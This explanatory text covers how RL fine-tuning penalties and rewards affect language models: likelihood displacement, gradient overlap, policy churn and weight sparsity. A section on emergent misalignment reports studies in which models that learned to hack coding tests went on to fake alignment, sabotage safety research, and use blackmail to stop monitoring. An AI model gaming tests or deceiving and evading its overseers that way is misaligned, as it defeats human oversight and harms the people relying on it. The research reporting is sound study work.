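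In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers to a significant share of the problems became less likely after an ordinary GRPO update. In two Qwen models, many became only slightly more likely. Without the penalties, the gains were much larger, and several times as large for many of the worst-affected problems. The researchers call this pattern lazy likelihood displacement, a term that covers both falls and unusually small rises. The penalties were not always the cause, since in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model the correct answers to some problems gained more likelihood with penalties than without them.

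The worst-affected problems tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30, of which there are 9. In one wrong attempt, the model listed the primes correctly, explained which ones to keep, then left 29 out of the final list and answered 8. GRPO penalised the whole attempt, including the correct list of primes. In another case, the answer was right but in the wrong format.

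As in DPO, the theory attributes the effect to similarity between hidden states. Penalising a token does more to lower the likelihood of the correct answers when its hidden state resembles those in the correct answers and the model's prediction errors at the two places are also similar. Deng and colleagues used this to score whole problems. For the DeepSeek model, the ten highest-scoring problems included five of the ten with the smallest likelihood gains, compared with fewer than two expected from a random ranking.

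The earlier result that a shared first line cancels out within a GRPO group holds only when the text is identical. If a correct attempt writes "17 × 20 = 340" and a wrong one writes "20 × 17 = 340", the gradients don't cancel, and the hidden states may be similar enough for the penalty on the second line to lower the probability of the first.

### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that a model can improve by learning only from penalties, despite the harm described above. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight answers per problem, using only the correct answers in one run and only the wrong ones in another. They measured both accuracy and diversity with Pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

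| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Trained only on wrong answers, the model came within a point of PPO and GRPO on single attempts at MATH and kept all of its original success rate over 256 attempts. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, stayed close to its starting level, while training only on correct answers cut entropy sharply. The AIME figures are weaker evidence because the test has 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 50.0 is a single problem.

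Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same softmax rule that produces squeezing. They emphasise that a penalty moves probability to other tokens according to the probabilities the model already gives them, and that the 1 − p effect keeps penalties small on tokens with probabilities near one, which often carry grammar or other basic knowledge. Their formula has an extra factor of p_y, which would make penalties on rare tokens very small. But the loss they used in training divides by the token's earlier probability, so the factor cancels on the first step and a rare token still gets nearly the full penalty.

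Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and concluded that the result holds only for certain models. Training on wrong answers alone matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both correct and wrong answers, only on Qwen2.5-7B-Math with 32 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B became worse at reasoning when trained on either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress when trained only on wrong answers and eventually produced garbled characters. When trained only on correct answers, it learned to guess without working through the problem. Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps on wrong answers alone.

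### What could reconcile the results

In theory, the two halves of Zhu and colleagues' experiment have the same objective, because the probability of a wrong answer is one minus the probability of a correct one. Lowering the first is the same as raising the second, and the average gradients are equal. The difference between the runs must come from training on a limited number of samples, and from details such as clipping and repeated steps on the same batch.

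Once all eight attempts at a problem are correct, training on wrong answers stops for that problem. Training on correct answers continues, and each update favours whichever wording the model happened to sample over other correct wordings, which would explain the loss of diversity. When all eight attempts are wrong, they receive the same penalty, and by the baseline argument these updates average to zero and add only noise. A model that fails often would therefore be harmed more by training on wrong answers alone. Neither paper tests this explanation, and it doesn't obviously account for the damage to the distilled DeepSeek model, which already reasons well.

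The effect of a penalty also depends on the probability of the penalised token. Suppose the prompt had asked for a Peruvian city other than the capital, with the same four starting probabilities, and the training program penalised Lima. The threshold for gaining would then be 0.538 − 0.70, which is below zero, so every rival gains. Lima falls to 0.595, while Cusco rises to 0.280, Arequipa to 0.113 and Quito to 0.012. Part of the probability Lima loses therefore still goes to Quito, another wrong answer. Entropy rises from 0.83 to 0.96, whereas the penalty on Quito lowered it to 0.63.

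Tang and colleagues found this pattern in training. In wrong answers, they scaled the penalties up or down for the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest or lowest probabilities. Entropy rose when they increased the penalties on high-probability tokens and fell when they increased them on low-probability ones. A policy mostly samples high-probability tokens, so on-policy training penalises them far more often than rare ones. DPO on a fixed dataset can keep penalising an answer long after the model has stopped producing it, although DPO's weight w shrinks as the gap widens.

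They also found that larger penalties at positions where the model had little doubt about the next token made entropy fall faster. The sampled token at such a position is usually a likely one, so under the softmax rule entropy should rise slightly. The rule describes one position at a time and leaves out the hidden states that positions share, which may be why it fails here.

The studies also measured different things. Deng and colleagues tracked the likelihood of particular correct solutions after one update, while Zhu and colleagues counted how often the model found any correct solution after a full training run. A penalty can make one written solution less likely while making success more likely overall. Deng and colleagues' full training runs support this. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing all penalties lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8 per cent,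 so the penalties were slightly useful on balance, even though they held back correct answers in the single-update test.

### Weaker and more selective penalties

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment with DPO, the most effective remedy was to keep only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but keeping more made the rates drop again. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but increased refusals by less. Filtering works best when a developer has pairs to spare, and nobody has shown that it helps with ordinary instruction-following.

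Ren and Sutherland's remedy keeps all the data. According to Deng and colleagues, the model first trains on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the rejected answer is no longer rare when it is penalised. In the city example, suppose supervised training first raised Quito to 0.30 and scaled the other answers down in proportion. Cusco would then lose about 3 per cent of its probability from the same penalty, instead of 30. The drawback is that the model temporarily learns to give the bad answer. GRPO already trains on answers sampled from the model and still shows displacement, so Deng and colleagues looked for a different solution.

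Their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token in a wrong answer by how much penalising it is expected to lower the likelihood of the group's correct answers. It then reduces or removes the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. High-scoring tokens are often correct steps, such as the words "odd" and "prime" in the counting problem. In single-update tests, NTHR increased the gain in likelihood of correct answers across all samples, while sparing the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

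The effect on accuracy is smaller and less certain. Deng and colleagues report these averages over five benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

Every average improved, but some of the benchmarks are tiny. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 12.5 points on the AMC test, which amounts to five more problems out of 40. Without that test, its average would have fallen slightly. The consistency across models is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is hard to judge from these figures.

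Zhu and colleagues instead multiply the reward for correct answers by 0.1 and keep penalties at full strength, a method they call Weighted-REINFORCE. On MATH, it solved 76.6 per cent of problems in one attempt, the same as PPO, and 96.7 per cent within 256 attempts. It also avoided the late decline seen with penalties alone. Tang and colleagues varied the relative weight of correct and wrong answers on Qwen2.5-7B-Math and got the best validation results when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones. The best ratio therefore seems to depend on the training setup, and both ratios come from Qwen mathematics models.

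Tang and colleagues also developed A3PO, a token-level method. Early in training, it increases the penalty on high-probability tokens in wrong answers and the reward for low-probability tokens in correct ones, since both changes keep entropy up. It then phases out the extra weight, because keeping it too long can make performance collapse. They report improvements with three models on five reasoning benchmarks.

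NTHR and A3PO can treat the same token in opposite ways. If a wrong answer contains "17 × 20 = 340" and the model gave that line a high probability, A3PO penalises it more heavily to preserve diversity, while NTHR may spare it because correct answers contain the same step. NTHR's criterion is better for preserving knowledge because it estimates the damage to correct answers directly. But it can only compare answers within one group, so it protects a correct step only if another attempt at the same problem succeeded. It also doesn't measure how the penalty affects answers to other prompts.

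## How a penalty on one prompt reaches other prompts

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a penalty for a wrong answer about Peru can also change its answers about Ecuador, arithmetic or computer code. The size of the change in another answer depends on how that answer and the penalized one use the shared weights. For small training steps, a short calculation gives the size and direction of the change.

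### The gradient-overlap rule

Let a be the answer that the training program rewards or penalises on prompt x, and let g be the gradient of log π(a|x). The policy-gradient step changes the weights by η · A · g. Now take an answer b to another prompt x′, and let g′ be the gradient of log π(b|x′). Multiplying each entry of g′ by the change in its weight and adding the products gives

Δ log π(b|x′) ≈ η · A · ⟨g, g′⟩

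*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule for RLVR and shows that its error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

The inner product ⟨g, g′⟩ measures how much the two gradients overlap. If it is positive, a penalty on a also makes b less likely. If it is negative, the penalty makes b more likely, and if it is zero, the probability of b doesn't change. Two answers can depend on the same weights and have no overlap, because the products for some weights can cancel the products for others. The overlap is symmetric, so an equal penalty on b would change the log-probability of a by the same amount.

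The rule has no term for topic. We can see the effect in a model that answers yes-or-no questions and has only two weights. It represents each question with two numbers, one for how strongly the wording invites a yes (as in "Quito is in Peru, isn't it?") and one for how arithmetical the question is. It answers yes with probability p = σ(w·x), where w·x is the inner product of the weights and the question's numbers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

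Suppose the weights are w = (1, 1) and the training program penalises "yes" on the question about Quito, x = (1, 0), with η = 2 and A = −1. The model gives "yes" a probability of p = σ(1) = 0.731, and the gradient of its log-probability is (1 − p)x = (0.269, 0). The weights therefore change by ηA(1 − p)x = (−0.538, 0), to (0.462, 1).

| Question | Features | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
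| About Peru, inviting a yes (penalised) | (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.614 |
| About arithmetic, inviting a yes | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.802 | 0.746 |
| About arithmetic, neutral wording | (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| About Peru, neutral wording | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| About arithmetic, inviting a no | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.550 | 0.628 |

The penalty changes the answer to the arithmetic question that invites a yes but not the answer to the neutral question about Peru, even though only the Peru question shares the penalised question's topic. When the wording of an arithmetic question invites a no, the penalty even makes "yes" more likely.

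For the second question in the table, the rule predicts a change in log-probability of −0.064, and the actual change is −0.073. The two differ because the step is very large. With η = 0.02, they agree to within 0.2 per cent.

### Overlap in a language model

A real network has too many weights to work through by hand, but the contribution of its last layer is simple. With h for the hidden state and e_a − p for the gradient on the logits, as before, the output vectors of one-token answers contribute

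⟨h, h′⟩ · ⟨e_a − p, e_b − p′⟩

to the overlap. The first factor is large when the model represents the two prompts similarly. The second compares the changes that the two answers would call for in the logits.

The earlier penalty was on "Quito" as a city in Peru, where the model gave Quito a probability of 0.01 and Lima 0.70. On a second prompt, which asks for the capital of Ecuador, the model gives Quito 0.50, Lima 0.30 and Guayaquil 0.20. The second factor for "Quito" on both prompts is 1 − 0.01 − 0.50 + 0.215 = 0.705, where 0.215 is the inner product of the two lists of probabilities. For "Lima" on the Ecuador prompt, the factor is −0.985. If the hidden states are similar, the penalty therefore makes the correct answer about Ecuador, Quito, less likely and the wrong answer, Lima, more likely.

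If the model had assigned a probability of 0.95 to Quito and 0.05 to Lima, the factor for "Quito" would have been only 0.085. In this example, the penalty's effect through this layer is therefore about one-eighth as large when the model is confident of the fact as when it is unsure. The other layers also contribute, and may increase or offset this effect.

### Policy churn in Atari agents

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured such side effects in agents that play Atari video games. These agents estimate the future score for each available action and usually take the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. Schaul and colleagues compared each agent's network with a copy one update older, using game states from the agent's stored experience, and counted how often the greedy action differed.

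Schaul and colleagues tested two agents on 15 games, with three runs per game. In DoubleDQN, which computes each update from 32 stored moves, one update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states. In R2D2, which has a larger network and uses 2,560 moves per update, one update changed it in about 6 per cent. The rate was still around 5 per cent late in training, when scores had stopped improving. At 10 per cent per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action in each state a million times on average. The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in a tenth of all states. The median guess was 1,000 updates, but the experiments showed that it takes about one.

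Several obvious explanations for the churn failed. It persisted with a fixed distribution of training data, with actual game returns as training targets instead of the agent's moving estimates, and in games where few actions were interchangeable. It dropped sharply when a linear model on top of frozen features replaced deep learning. Overlap could explain this, because a deep network can change the features that many states share.

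A tiny change in the network can change the greedy action. If two actions have estimates of 5.01 and 5.00, a shift of 0.02 can reverse their order. A training method that widens the gaps between actions substantially reduced churn, so near-ties account for part of the effect. These agents also learn estimates of future scores, whereas a language model trained with PPO or GRPO learns probabilities directly and samples from them. The 10 per cent figure therefore shows how far one update can reach in a shared network, but it does not measure how many facts a language model loses per update.

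Churn also helped agents explore. Agents normally take some random actions to discover new strategies. Schaul and colleagues removed this randomness after an initial phase, and in many games the agents still learned well, because the changing policy varied their actions enough. When the agents also had to choose actions using a copy of the network that was rarely updated, performance collapsed in most games.

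### Spillover between preference pairs

The effect of a single update on a language model is easiest to see with DPO. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prepared four answers to each of 64 prompts: a preferred answer, a rejected answer, an answer written independently of both, and a version of the preferred answer with small edits, such as synonyms.

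After one training step on one pair of answers, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected answer less likely, while the probability of the independent answer barely changed. The edited answer also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the training data.

Kim and colleagues then took one training step on the whole set of pairs, and many of the preferred answers became less likely. This contradicts their theory, which assumes that training can adjust each answer separately. In that theory, an answer becomes more likely when it wins more of its comparisons in the data than the model predicts. At the start of DPO, the model predicts that each answer in a pair wins half the time. The preferred answer always wins in the data, so every preferred answer should become more likely. They conclude that the pairs interfered with each other through similarities between their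 answers.

The comparison supports this because each pair had the expected effect when trained alone. It is not conclusive, though. The combined step adds up the gradients of all the pairs, so it is probably larger, and the first-order rule is less accurate for larger steps. Interference between pairs also cannot be the only cause of likelihood displacement, since Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single pair.

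### Learning some problems at the expense of others

Nguyen and colleagues looked for interference in full RLVR runs. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they sampled four answers to each problem from each model. They then tracked how each update changed the probability of the correct answers.

These correct answers became less likely during training, and the average update pushed their probability down more strongly late in training than early on. Success on single attempts at the test problems kept rising, but after about 300 steps, the share of test problems that the smaller Qwen model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below its starting level. Across pairs of checkpoints from the same run, the share of problems solved over 128 attempts tended to fall when the probability of correct answers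 fell.

The results on Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, were as follows (in per cent):

| Model | Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 16.8 | 70.7 |
| | GRPO | 24.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 11.6 | 66.9 |
| | GRPO | 29.4 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 8.3 | 49.3 |
| | GRPO | 15.8 | 50.7 |

Across the three models and four tests, single-attempt success rose in all 12 cases, and success over many attempts fell in 10. The change in the probability of the old answers is ambiguous by itself, because the model may have switched to other correct solutions. The drops in success over many attempts are better evidence of interference, because the models were not trained on the test problems.

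The Qwen models can solve a problem by writing code or by reasoning in words. On the training problems, answers in words were more often correct at first, and the model gradually stopped writing code during training. But code had been more accurate on Minerva, so this shift plausibly explains the fall there.

GRPO can also make interference worse by favouring problems that the model already solves. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, that problem adds nothing to the update, so it doesn't counter the changes that easier problems make to the shared weights. Correct solutions to the hard problem can then become rarer, which makes it more likely that every attempt in a later group will fail too. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern winner-take-all.

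The usual limits on drift do little to stop a penalty on one prompt from affecting others. Clipping applies only to tokens in the current batch. In these runs, the share of tokens outside the clipping range stayed stable in the training batches but rose steadily on answers collected before training. The usual KL penalty is averaged over answers sampled from the current policy, so it gives almost no weight to an answer the policy has stopped giving.

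Nguyen and colleagues' method, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and replaces the usual KL penalty with one that averages over the original model's answers. With SELF, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 30.4 per cent of Minerva problems in one attempt and 71.7 per cent in 256, both higher than with GRPO. This suggests the losses are avoidable, but SELF makes both changes at once, so we can't tell from the scores which one helped.

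### From narrow training to broad misbehaviour

In all these cases, the affected prompts resembled the trained ones, but the effect can reach much further. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for the eradication of humanity. When training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

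Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with reinforcement learning in production programming environments that allowed reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that their models learned to exploit the environments and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be better aligned than they were.

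Jose and Stastny replicated the main result independently. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would usually fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The prompt hinted at these tricks. As a control, they trained the same model on a version of the environment where the tricks did not work.

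Within 24 training steps, the runs that learned to cheat were doing so nearly every time. The researchers then gave the models situations unrelated to programming. In one, an AI system could use blackmail to stop its operators from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour rose as cheating became more common, but did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat or in the control runs. The comparison with the control runs is strong evidence that the cheating, and not just the programming practice, contributed to the rise.

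In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than a model that had not seen them. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misbehaviour. The model's stated opinions were a poor guide to how the reward's effects would spread. Placing a similar message in the prompt during the reinforcement learning, known as inoculation prompting, prevented the broader misbehaviour in these runs.

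These experiments reinforce bad behaviour instead of penalising it. In the gradient-overlap rule, switching to a penalty changes only the sign of A, so a single penalty on the same output would push the same answers to other prompts in the opposite direction. The effects do not stay symmetric over a long run, because the policy soon stops producing penalised outputs but keeps producing rewarded ones.

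### How well emergent misalignment replicates

Attempts to reproduce the insecure-code result in open models have had mixed success. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, usually with two runs per model. Of 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three gave inconsistent results, six showed no effect, and one showed no effect in its only run.

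Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which included insecure code, wrong financial advice and flattery. They tested the models for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 items and left out items from the same subject area as the training data. For each kind, they divided the increase in its rate by the largest increase possible. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent counts as 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points.

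Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. These models scored near zero, so the bad answers caused most of the effect, rather than fine-tuning itself.

Both extreme results are uncertain. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. The fine-tuning adjusted attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, so the method may have had less effect on that model. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset.

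Much of the disagreement between studies seems to come from differences in training data and test questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original experiment, but it raised the score for discrimination by 0.18. The data made a large difference for Llama-3.3-70B. Insecure code had no consistent effect on it in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, but the model scored 0.306 on average in Domingues and colleagues' tests and became misaligned when Jose and Stastny rewarded it for cheating.

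Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The first round produced broad misalignment. About 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove it, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They also found no pattern in the weight changes that reliably coincided with the misbehaviour.

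This is a good reason to distrust claims about how quickly a model recovers or whether it becomes immune. It is weaker evidence against emergent misalignment itself, which appeared in their own first round of training. In the same model, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found misaligned answers in only 1.8 to 8.0 per cent of cases, with no clear difference between insecure code and the comparison data. Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, but the amount varies so widely that a result from one model and dataset is weak evidence about another.

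### Why a general change may be easier to learn

Training a model on bad medical advice can also affect its answers on other subjects. One explanation is that giving bad advice on everything is easier to learn than giving bad advice only about medicine.

A model with two features shows how training on one prompt could affect others. Suppose one feature promotes bad advice in general and has the value 3 on every prompt. The other promotes it only in medicine, and has the value 1 on medical prompts and 0 elsewhere. A gradient step on a medical prompt changes the two weights in proportion to these values. If the general weight rises by 0.3 and the medical weight by 0.1, the logit for bad advice rises by 1.0 on medical prompts (3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1) and by 0.9 on all other prompts (3 × 0.3).

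The narrow solution would leave the general weight unchanged and raise the medical weight by 1.0. It fits the medical data equally well, but its total weight change would be 1.0, more than three times the general solution's √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32. Gradient descent reaches the solution with the smaller change unless something in the data discourages it. Good answers to non-medical questions would discourage the general solution by pushing the general weight back down.

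The argument depends on the model already having a strong general feature of this kind. In a second explanation, that feature could be a malicious character. Models learn to imitate many sorts of characters from their original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen a malicious one. In the study of the persona subspace, broad misalignment did not form when training blocked changes along certain internal directions linked to the model's character. However, removing those directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and blocking them may have left the model unable to represent any character at all.

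A third explanation is the intention implied by the data, such as a programmer's intention to hide security flaws from a user. The three explanations are partly compatible, since a malicious character could be the general feature and hidden flaws could activate it. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet say which matters most.

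### Harmful interference and useful generalisation

Gradient overlap between prompts means that a penalty on one prompt can make a model's answers to others worse, but it also lets the model solve problems it has never seen. A model with separate weights for every prompt would have no overlap and no interference, but it would learn nothing about 17 × 25 from practising 17 × 24.

After Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its single-attempt success rate on the MATH-500 test rose from 26.6 to 54.1 per cent, although it had not trained on those problems. The same training reduced the share of AIME 2025 problems it could solve at least once in many attempts from 48.2 to 25.3 per cent.

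To tell whether a penalty's effect on a second prompt is useful or harmful, an investigator has to know the right answer to that prompt, because the gradient overlap is the same either way. In the yes-or-no example, the penalty lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.802 to 0.746 on an arithmetic question that invited agreement. If the correct answer is no, the model has usefully learned to resist leading questions, but if it is yes, the change is harmful interference.

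For a language model, this means testing it before and after training on prompts far from the training data that have checkable answers. The test should include several attempts per prompt, since single-attempt accuracy rose in all of Nguyen and colleagues' runs while other solutions disappeared. It also needs a comparison model trained on the same prompts with different answers or rewards. Without one, a developer who finds worse answers about Ecuador cannot tell whether the penalty on "Quito" caused them or whether any further training on questions about Peru would have done the same.

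## Which weights a reward changes

Comparing a model's weights before and after training covers every weight, whereas testing the model covers only the prompts someone thought to include. If the comparison showed that a reward had changed only a small group of weights, studying that group might reveal which parts of the model's knowledge the reward had changed.

### The 2025 finding

In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models and seemed to find that reinforcement learning changes only a minority of a model's weights. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

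The changed weights were spread over nearly all of the model's matrices, but layer normalisation, which rescales values between layers, hardly changed. The updates also had almost full rank, so they acted in nearly as many independent directions as the matrices allow. A sparse update can have full rank. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 1,000, although only 0.1 per cent of its entries are non-zero.

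Different runs tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. The overlap stayed above chance even when the training data and the algorithm also differed.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen. The new models scored at least as well as the originals. More than 90 per cent of their weights had the same values as the originals', and all matched to within 0.0001. That tolerance is lenient, because the untrained model would also nearly pass if training moves most weights by less than 0.0001.

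### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, the available values are about 0.000061 apart, so the value after 0.0100098 is 0.0100708. Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight, add the updates to this copy, and round it to bfloat16 whenever the model computes an answer.

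Suppose a weight starts at 0.0100098 and each training step adds 0.000003. The next value the rounded weight can take is 0.0100708, so it changes only when the 32-bit copy passes the halfway point, 0.0100403. After ten steps the copy is at 0.0100398 and the rounded weight hasn't changed. The eleventh step takes the copy to 0.0100428, and the rounded weight jumps to 0.0100708. A comparison of the rounded weights would show no change for ten steps, then a change about 20 times the size of the eleventh update, most of it due to earlier rewards.

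Some programs keep no 32-bit copy, and in those the weight in the example would never change. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training directly in bfloat16 needs larger learning rates to make up for lost updates.

### Corrected counts

The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values grows with the size of the number, so a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can miss real changes. If a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, it passes as unchanged, although the two values are about 134 steps apart in bfloat16. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a relative tolerance instead, which counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. These are some of their results:

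| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, mathematics and code | 0.6 |
| The model from the row above | GRPO, mathematics and code | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, mathematics | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforce++, mixed tasks | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO, mathematics | 91.7 |

Across all the models checked, RLVR left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged. The two Qwen3-14B models make the fairest comparison, since they started from the same weights and reached similar scores in mathematics. RLVR therefore changed a smaller share of the stored weights than SFT did, but in some models it still changed well over half of them.

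The 32-bit copies give a very different picture. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, recorded both versions of the weights while training Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO. They compared the weights just before and just after each update, and then repeated the count in other formats:

| Number format | Weights that changed in an update (%) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46 |
| 16-bit with finer steps (FP16) | 2.43 |
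| bfloat16 | 0.61 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07 |

The updates changed 99.46 per cent of the 32-bit weights, but rounding hid most of the changes. Four other training setups gave nearly the same figures for 32-bit and bfloat16.

These percentages are for single updates, while the earlier ones are for whole training runs, over which small changes accumulate. A single update can therefore change 0.6 per cent of a model's bfloat16 weights even if far more have changed by the end of training.

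Reinforcement learning changes nearly all, some or none of a model's weights, depending on how a change is defined and how large it must be to count. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. In a fully fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, no weight passed that threshold.

### Learning rate and optimiser

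Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Most language-model training instead uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's recent gradients by an estimate of their usual size. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.2 and one with a steady gradient of 0.0002 then both move by about the learning rate at each step. The distance a weight moved is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the rewarded output depended on it.

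*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes the sparsity of weight updates to the limited precision of bfloat16. An update usually has to exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored bfloat16 value immediately. At a learning rate of 0.000003, this limits immediate changes mostly to weights smaller than 0.00077. In the five models examined, 95 to 98 per cent of weights were larger than that. About 99 per cent of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, so the sparsity can't be explained by the reward failing to reach most weights.

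If this explanation is right, a higher learning rate should make the sparsity disappear. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the rate, it largely did. Developers can't raise the rate far, however, because large updates destabilise reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above roughly 0.000005. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher rates, so step size, not the reward, probably explains part of the difference in sparsity between the two methods. The training data also matters. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 91 per cent of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left less than 8 per cent unchanged.

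The choice of optimiser has an even larger effect. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with AdamW and with plain gradient descent at a much larger learning rate. AdamW changed 8.7 per cent of the weights and gradient descent changed about 0.01 per cent, but the trained models' average scores on six tests were 55.6 and 55.8 respectively. The average rank of the updates was 88 per cent of the maximum with AdamW and 26 per cent with gradient descent. Reaching that level of accuracy evidently did not require changing most of the weights that AdamW visibly changed. The near-full rank in the original finding also seems to be due in large part to the optimiser.

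AdamW also makes it harder to tell which batch of rewards caused a weight change, because its running average mixes the current gradient with earlier ones. In supervised training, the average and the new gradient pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but in reinforcement learning they were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of −0.007. Each reinforcement learning step therefore moves the weights partly in directions that don't come from the current batch of rewards.

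The 2025 claim holds only as a description of the rounded weights. RLVR leaves many more of them unchanged than SFT usually does, the changes reach nearly every matrix, and the sets of weights changed in separate runs overlap more than chance predicts. The 32-bit measurements contradict the claim that most weights take no part in training.

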